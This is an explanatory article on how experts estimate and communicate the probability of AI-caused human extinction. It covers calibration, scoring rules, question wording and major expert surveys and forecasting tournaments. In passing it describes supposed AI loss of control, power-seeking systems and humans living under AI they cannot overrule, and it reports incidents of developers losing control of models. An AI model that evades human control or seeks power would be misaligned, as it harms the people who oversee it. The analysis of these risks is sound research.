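# Communicating Uncertainty About AI Extinction Risk When Experts Disagree

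## What does a probability of AI extinction mean, and when is it calibrated?

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes humanity to die out, or nearly so, by a stated date. There are no past cases to count, so estimates are individual people's judgements, and they range from less than one in a million to near certainty. One estimate became world news in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct and that people at the company do believe AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI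 labs are gambling with our lives*).

Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and said he worried about what the technology might become if it starts to improve itself. But he did not explain how AI would wipe people out, as the news site GDN Online noted, so readers could not tell what the figure was based on. He had argued part of the case in an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for colleagues at Anthropic, where he rates most current language models as "pretty well aligned". *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), an engineer's blog post, argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert estimate, even though no field has a track record of predicting such events.

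The post also gave no range. "More than 10%" is a floor that both 11% and 90% satisfy. People retelling it quickly treated the floor as the estimate. Gold's readers hear "10%", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared the post to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-10 chance of catastrophe before takeoff. Readers also couldn't tell how firmly Hubinger held the number, or whether a month of new evidence might have moved it to 3% or 40%.

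Hubinger's post was easy to misread on how many experts agree, because he wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" about the 10%. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), his colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, but this was his impression of colleagues and included no number. Surveys come closer to measuring agreement. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), roughly two fifths to a half of the AI researchers who responded gave a probability above 10%, depending on the wording, though the question covered a broader event than Hubinger's and had no ten-year limit.

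### Probability as degree of belief

Hubinger's number is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly one person expects something. An insurer can base a 1% chance of a house fire in ten years on records of past fires, but Hubinger's number is not based on any such record. If an urn holds 100 balls and ten are red, someone whose degree of belief in AI extinction within ten years is 10% considers extinction exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at random. (Philosophers often define degrees of belief through bets, but that works badly here because nobody who bet on extinction could collect.) Degrees of belief are personal, but they must be consistent with one another. A person who gives 10% to extinction within a decade cannot consistently give 5% to extinction within a century, because the century includes the decade.

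In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, described these numbers as subjective beliefs meant to give a rough idea of how serious he thinks the danger is, and said he had no model that could yield "precise or stable estimates". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gives a probability of 10% to 20% but says that anyone who offers such a figure is making a wild guess from gut feeling. Gold calls the figures subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgement. The people who publish these numbers and at least one person who wants them to stop therefore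 largely agree about what the numbers are, but disagree about whether publishing them does any good.

A degree of belief can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. If a fair coin has not been tossed yet, the probability of heads is 50%, and no amount of study will improve on that estimate because the uncertainty lies in the toss itself. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you have no evidence about which, the probability of heads is also 50%, but looking at the coin would change it to 0 or 100%. This second kind of uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge.

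Most of the uncertainty about AI extinction seems to be epistemic, because it concerns questions that have answers nobody knows yet. Christiano's worry depends on whether AI systems that do AI research will speed up their own improvement enough to overcome shortages of computing power, and on whether training by reward produces systems that seek power. A 10% estimate may therefore mean that its holder sees a 10% chance that the problem is too hard to solve in time and extinction is almost certain, and a 90% chance that there was never much danger. Or it may mean that its holder sees a moderate risk however the technical questions are answered. In the first case, good research could change the estimate greatly. Axios describes a 10% figure inside the labs as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which fits the first case better.

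Estimates of AI extinction risk rest almost entirely on judgement, whereas estimates for some natural risks can draw on data. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. The long survival of the genus *Homo* similarly implies that the chance of extinction from natural causes of this kind is at most 1 in 870,000 per year. Getting from the chance of an asteroid impact to the chance of extinction still requires judgement, because researchers disagree about whether an impact would kill everyone.

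### The event, the date and the conditions

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner points out that some speakers use it to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. These three events need separate names.

- **Extinction** is the death of all humans, or nearly all. Some forecasting questions set the line at fewer than 5,000 survivors.
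- **Catastrophe** has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another of 10% of the world's population. Forecasting studies often use the death of more than 10% of people within five years.
- **Existential catastrophe** is extinction or a comparably permanent loss. People might survive indefinitely under AI systems that they can never again overrule, and that would count.

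Extinction is a special case of each of the other outcomes, so it can't be more probable than any of them. How much less probable it is depends on how likely the broader outcome is to end in extinction. Christiano's 15% is for loss of control, after which, he writes, "most people could die". If he thought that everyone would die in half of such cases, his figure for extinction by that route would be 7.5%. He would still have to add the probability that AI causes extinction while people remain in charge, for instance by helping someone design a disease. One person's answers can also differ widely. *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two figures from Hinton: 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and over 50% for "the existential threat".

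Few public estimates of the probability of AI extinction are fully specified. Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is more specific than most. Its estimate of about 5%, which Carlsmith calls subjective and highly unstable, applies up to a stated date and covers only scenarios in which six listed premises all hold.

| Person | Figure | Event | By when | Reported in |
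|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | Stanciuc |
| Christiano | 4%, 15% | irreversible loss of control | one year, three years | Christiano |
| Carlsmith | about 5% | existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | 2070 | *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | human extinction | no date reported | Axios |
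| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date reported | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | no date reported | Scribner |

A probability of extinction depends heavily on the period it covers. A constant 10% risk per decade would become 65% over a century, because the chance of surviving all ten decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. Presumably nobody thinks the risk is constant. Christiano clearly doesn't, since 4% a year for three years would make 11.5%, and his 15% therefore implies that the second and third years are more dangerous than the first. A figure with no date could come from a very worried person thinking about 2036 or a fairly relaxed one thinking about the next thousand years.

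Leaving out a condition can also mislead listeners. Suppose someone thinks extinction has a 50% chance if governments do nothing and a 2% chance if they act, and she thinks there is an 80% chance they will act. Her overall probability is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 12%. She could honestly report 50%, 12% or 2%, and a listener who missed the "if" would think these figures contradicted each other. A real case is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a question from Grace and colleagues' survey to the audience of a talk at Harvard, adding a parenthesis that contained the word "unimpeded". The audience's median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. The added word may explain some of that gap, but so may a self-selected audience, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress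 between the surveys. The two medians alone are not enough to separate these effects.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To judge a probability that specifies an event, a date and its conditions, forecasters usually look first at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster says "20%" on 50 occasions and the event follows on ten of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If it follows on 20, the events she gave a 20% chance happened 40% of the time.

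Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30 of every 100 days, Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts lack discrimination, which is the ability to separate wet days from dry ones. Ben's forecasts have it. Over 100 days, he says 60% on 40 days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. Clara reads the same clouds and sorts the days the same way, but she says 100% where Ben says 60% and 0% where he says 10%.

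The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both qualities. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Credit for discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
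| Clara | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Each score is 0.21 plus the calibration error, minus the credit for discrimination. The 0.21 comes from the town's weather and is the same for everyone. Clara knows as much as Ben but scores worse than Anna, who knows only the average, because Clara's overconfidence adds more to her score than her knowledge takes off.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. She expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so she expects the best score when she reports her true belief. A scoring rule with this property is *proper*. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed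 10%, or any other probability below 50%, would do best by reporting zero. The Brier score does little to discourage misreporting of small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0.01%, a hundredfold understatement, raises her expected score by only about 0.0001. This is a weakness for forecasts of extinction, where disagreements are often between small numbers.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

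Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so testing it takes many forecasts, and human extinction provides only one. A single event cannot show that a 10% forecast was badly calibrated, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Even 50 forecasts at 10% are a coarse test, because the forecaster should expect five of the events to happen, but anything from two to eight would be unremarkable.

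A single extinction forecast is even harder to evaluate than an ordinary single forecast, because people can score it only if they survive. If everyone is alive in 2036, Hubinger's forecast, read as exactly 10%, gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a sceptic's forecast of 0.1% gets a better score of 0.000001. If everyone has died, the scores are 0.81 and 0.998, in Hubinger's favour, but nobody is left to compute them. Every score that anyone computes on this question will therefore favour whoever gave the lowest probability. A forecaster who cared only about her visible record should say zero whatever she believed, so the Brier score is no longer proper here.

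Survival would also be weak evidence about who had been right. An observer who initially considered the 10% view and the 0.1% view equally likely would still give the 10% view a probability of about 47% after ten safe years. People can score the same forecasters on other questions that do resolve, but whether skill on those questions carries over to extinction risk is debatable.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "calibrated" in a different sense from forecasters. Its "calibrated language" consists of words tied to fixed probability ranges, such as "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%. An author who believes an event has a 4% chance and calls it "very unlikely" has used this language correctly, whatever happens later. Forecasters ask whether the events that author calls very unlikely happen less than a tenth of the time,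 which only a record of outcomes can show. A report on AI could therefore meet the IPCC's standard in every sentence and still rest on badly calibrated forecasts.

Climate assessment has two tools for uncertain expert judgement. The IPCC's fixed vocabulary gives authors shared words for how likely something is and how well founded the finding is. Performance weighting combines experts' estimates by giving more weight to experts who do better on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

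## What have surveys of experts found?

Across surveys of experts, the median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction, or something close to it, ranges from 0.38% to 25%. For AI researchers as a group, the median is about 5%. The surveys sampled different kinds of people and asked different questions. Some counted only near-total extinction by 2100, while others included a permanent loss of human control at any date. Within each survey, individuals disagreed much more than the groups did.

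### Surveys that asked about extinction

The largest survey with estimates of extinction risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 to take part, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

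Each respondent received one of three extinction questions at random. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The second asked only about cases where this happened because people could not control advanced AI. Its median was higher, at 10% (661 answers), even though it covers a narrower event. The third asked the first question again but limited it to the next 100 years, and its median was 5% (655 answers). The means for the three questions were between 14% and 19%. All three questions include permanent disempowerment, so these figures are closer to probabilities of existential catastrophe than of extinction.

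Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they were to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The median was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. But when Baobao Zhang and colleagues gave the same five outcomes to authors from two of these conferences in 2019, the median for the worst one was 2%. Their survey had a slightly higher response rate (20%).

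AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions another round in 2024, with results "coming soon". The 2023 answers are now three years old.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved far fewer people but took much more of their time. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future: experts in fields relevant to existential risk, and superforecasters, whose record of accuracy comes from short-range questions. Participants forecast alone, then debated in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their forecasts. The organisers offered money for persuasive reasoning and for accuracy. Nobody could check a forecast for 2100, so participants also predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer the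 long-range questions, and the organisers rewarded the closest predictions.

For the AI extinction question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people, by a given year. The figures usually quoted are the medians for 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, an eightfold difference. The relative difference was larger for earlier dates. The medians were 0.03% and 1.1% for 2050, a factor of about 37, and 0.0001% and 0.02% for 2030, a factor of 200.

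People often attribute the 3% to "domain experts", which makes the group sound larger than it was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. Only about 30 of the 59 specialists worked on AI, and 3% was their median estimate. In a group that small, recruiting a few different people could have changed the median a lot. The 95% confidence interval, which estimates how much the median would vary between samples of this size, runs from 0.49% to 10% for the AI specialists and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. These intervals describe uncertainty about what each group thinks and are not ranges for the risk itself.

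The highest figures come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, agreed to publish their survey answers. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. A published summary describes these figures as probabilities of human extinction by 2100.

### Catastrophe, worries and support for slowing down

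The most recent forecasts from a standing panel are about catastrophes directly caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel used the common threshold for a catastrophe, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered separately for slow progress up to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

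In the slow world, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid world, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. A person's overall estimate depends on how likely they think each world is. For example, an expert who held both median views for 2100 and gave the rapid world a 25% chance and the slow world 75% would put the overall risk at 4%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

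The panel also forecast the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than experts about this event, although they had been less pessimistic about extinction in 2022. They don't seem to be sceptical of AI harm in general, and their low extinction forecasts may have more to do with how hard they think it is to kill everyone.

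Other studies are harder to place on this scale. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer again after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The researchers used their own definition of "catastrophic", so the results should not be read as forecasts of the event in the LEAP question.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?", and few of them named extinction. The survey did not ask for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is too strong for an open question about a person's biggest worry, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry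 most about disinformation, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, the spread of false information ranked highest of eleven worrying scenarios, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, yet the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%. The London result is good evidence of what AI researchers are worried about, and the team says that the value of the answers does not lie in prediction.

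Two further surveys from 2026 report shares of people instead of probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at 2% or 60%. In a survey of US national security leaders presented in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Each leader had a personal threshold, so the 61% could include one who puts the risk at 1% and finds that too high, and another who puts it at 30%.

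| Who answered, and when | Number | Event | By when | Median | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, October 2023 | 1,321 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | no limit | 5% | 47% gave at least 10% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | 661 | the same, through inability to control AI | no limit | 10% | 51% gave at least 10% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | 655 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | within 100 years | 5% | 41% gave at least 10% |
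| AI authors, October 2023 | 2,704 | "extremely bad" outcome, if machines outdo workers at every task | long run | 5% | mean 9%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% | interval for median 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts, 2022 | about 30 | the same | 2100 | 3% | interval for median 0.49% to 10% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | 15 | the same | 2100 | 4.75% | interval for median 1.9% to 14% |
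| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | – | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 1% and 5% by 2050 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | human extinction | 2100 | 25% | mean 34% |
| AI researchers, University College London | over 4,000 | none (open question about worries) | – | – | few named extinction |

### Disagreement within each group

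The eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts is much smaller than the gaps between individuals. In the 2022 tournament, the 5th percentile of answers for AI extinction by 2100 was reportedly about one in a million, and the 95th percentile was about 37%, roughly 370,000 times higher.

Superforecasters alone covered an even wider range. Their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer, and a few answered exactly zero. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' answers ranged from around one in a thousand to near certainty. Months of paid debate barely narrowed the differences. Part of the spread may be noise, because some participants later complained that others had answered carelessly, for example by giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. But carelessness can't explain why AI specialists who had written out their reasons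 still gave answers across most of the scale.

AI authors were divided too. On the fourth question in the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than 5%, while 38% gave them 10% or more. No more than 36% can have answered zero, because 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. On the three extinction questions, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%. (The paper sometimes describes these people as giving more than 10%. That can't be right for the second question, because no more than half of the answers can lie above a median of 10%.)

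The mean is higher than the median in every survey that reports both, because answers can't go below zero but can go far above 5%. If nine people answer 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.9%, much like the pattern among AI authors. If the most worried person's answer drops from 80% to 20%, the mean falls to 9.2% and the median doesn't change. If the second person's answer instead drops from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the median still doesn't change and the mean falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Reporting only the mean therefore gives most of the influence to the most worried respondents. Neither average reflects the disagreement among people who all think the risk is small, although their estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

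The median can also stay the same while opinion shifts considerably, if many people give the same round number. About a fifth of AI authors gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%, and presumably most of them wrote exactly 5%. So although the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, the median stayed at 5%. AI Impacts added four publication venues to the sample in 2023, but authors from the new and old venues gave similar answers.

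### Who was asked and who answered

Critics of the AI Impacts survey usually object that 85% of the people it reached did not respond, and that those who did may have been unusually worried about AI. AI Impacts checked this in part by comparing public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Researchers in Asia were somewhat under-represented, and respondents who had studied there gave higher risk estimates, so this bias would make the survey's results too low.

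AI Impacts replies that the median of 5% cannot be explained by worried researchers being more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in irritation when extinction came up. The organisation also found a median of 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to sound an alarm.

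This is a good answer to the claim that alarmed researchers were overrepresented in the survey, but a weaker one to the possibility that researchers who find the subject silly stayed away. On the fourth question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, a difference of ten points, the median for everyone contacted would have been below 5%. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents may decline because of their opinions. If all of those people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, about 53% of everyone contacted would still give at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. A median of around 5% therefore looks fairly safe, though the evidence for it is partly a guess about people who never answered.

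The means and the shares of respondents who gave 10% or more are less reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If such people were also more likely to respond, their answers would have raised the mean even if the median did not change.

AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but its criticisms of the London survey are specific. The London team got a 4% response rate, does not appear to have reported any attempt to measure how those who replied differed from those who didn't, and apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. A low response rate matters less for an open question about worries than for a numerical estimate, but it means the finding that few researchers named extinction describes only the unusually willing minority who replied.

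The smaller surveys have a selection problem that a higher response rate would not fix. People who think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction rarely make a career of preventing it, so a median of 25% among safety leaders partly reflects who enters the field. The tournament had a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and extinction from AI has long been a prominent concern in that movement. Among sceptics, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has declined to give a figure, saying only that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid. Nobody seems to have surveyed committed sceptics as a group, and a survey of probability estimates will miss those who refuse to give one.

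It is also unclear what expertise survey respondents should have. A person who trains image classifiers knows a lot about machine learning, but an extinction forecast also depends on how governments respond, what weapons become possible and how isolated communities survive. In the AI Impacts survey, only about 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Superforecasters are generally skilled at estimating probabilities but usually have less technical knowledge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on its short-run questions, so those results give no clear reason to prefer either group.

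### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons are most reliable between groups that answered the same question at the same time. For example, the tournament's superforecasters really did think AI extinction by 2100 was less likely than its AI experts did.

Figures from different surveys can sometimes be compared when one event includes the other. In a post, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The median LEAP expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Extinction by 2036 would also count as a catastrophe by 2050, so Hubinger is clearly more worried than the median expert on that panel, and differences of definition can't explain the gap. Similarly, the safety leaders' 25% is five times the AI authors' figure, and if the published summary describes their question correctly, it was for a narrower event and an earlier deadline.

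A difference between two estimates can mean little when one event includes the other. AI authors gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and the tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction by 2100. One person could consistently hold both views, because the first event is broader and has about two more decades in which to happen. The two figures are therefore not evidence that AI authors were more worried than the tournament's experts.

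Some pairs of questions can't be ranked because each covers outcomes that the other excludes. Only the AI authors' question covers people losing control of their future without mass deaths, and only the LEAP question covers AI killing a fifth of humanity but leaving the rest in charge. The 5% from AI authors and the 2% to 10% from LEAP experts therefore don't confirm each other, even though they overlap. The LEAP figures also give only an upper limit on the probability of extinction in each world. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was a little under a fifth of their median for AI catastrophe (0.38% against 2.13%), but LEAP's experts may not divide the risk in the same way.

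The surveys also date from different times in a fast-moving field. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the AI Impacts survey closed a year later. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of the national security survey, said that many respondents had needed to update their predictions in the last few months, and that incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models happened after the survey closed. A rise from the tournament's 3% to a higher figure in 2026 could mean that experts changed their minds, but it could equally come from a new sample or a broader question. Telling these explanations apart requires asking the same question repeatedly of the same kind of sample, and among the extinction surveys only AI Impacts has published several rounds.

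## Why do the answers differ so much?

Two people can give different probabilities because they disagree about the world, or because they express similar beliefs as different numbers. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters looks mostly like real disagreement, since both groups answered the same questions in the same format. But a question's format can change answers a lot, and researchers have barely tested how much it changes experts' answers.

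### Percentages and odds

The most dramatic evidence comes from the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same group ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). In this format, the median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The medians from the percentage format were 750,000 and 600,000 times higher, respectively.

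This result may not come from the odds format alone, though it is often described that way, because the institute changed two things at once. The new question asked for odds and also came with a list of examples, mostly tiny numbers, which may have acted as anchors (numbers that pull people's answers towards them). Separating the two effects would take a version with percentages and the same examples, and another with odds and more ordinary examples. People who are asked the same thing twice may also suspect that their first answer was wrong.

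There is some evidence that the examples affected the answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which his team removed the lowest examples from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest number still on it. So 1 in 30 million is probably not what the public really believes either. Many respondents seem to have thought something like "extremely unlikely" and chosen a listed number to express it. Karger also cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers that she was an optimist about AI extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

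As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. The effect may be smaller for them, because many of the experts already had a number in mind and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even if the format moved AI experts by only half as many powers of ten as it moved the public, their median for AI extinction by 2100 would drop from 3% to about 1 in 26,000.

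Experts do respond to wording on other questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, asked some for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers, but the researchers' answers differed between the two wordings on every prediction question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to be able to do every occupation decades later than every task, although an occupation is just a set of tasks. The same survey's median was higher for the narrower of two extinction questions (10% against 5%). This may be another wording effect, but it is only a factor of two, far smaller than the factor of 600,000.

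### Earlier estimates as anchors

Published estimates can also anchor forecasts. Karger recalls that some experts in the 2022 tournament based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-ten risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

If several experts base their estimates on Ord's, their agreement adds little evidence beyond his original estimate. Unlike a shared question format, a figure that experts trust and superforecasters dismiss could also widen the gap between the two groups. The size of this effect is unknown, because measuring it would require showing the earlier estimate to a random half of the experts, and no one seems to have run such a test for extinction risk.

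### The dispute over a panel question

In November 2025, the institute published the first results from LEAP, its standing panel, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

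Suppose, adapting titotal's example, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, even though her probability of rapid progress is 23%. If LEAP used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

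Probably few panellists did this sum. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to answer. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore probably combines answers to different questions.

The institute corrected its text, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that even if people still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was, anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Karger said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted much of this and suggested also asking for the plain probability, which seems right.

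The error matters less for extinction risk than it might appear. If a reader ignored the moderate scenario and used the 23% to weight LEAP's later forecasts for rapid and slow progress, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 3.8%, compared with 4.9% using the 36%. The dispute shows that experts can misread a carefully written question and that the people who wrote it can misreport the answers, but it is not evidence that experts have no stable view of the risk.

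### The adversarial collaboration

The best test of whether the disagreement survives clear questions and long discussion is an adversarial collaboration that the institute ran in April and May 2023. In this kind of study, opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the study, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

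Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which many people live under AI rule with a working economy would not count.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, most with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

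The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had started to react to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so we can't infer from the size of this gap how divided experts are in general. But the study can show what makes such a gap shrink. Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap.

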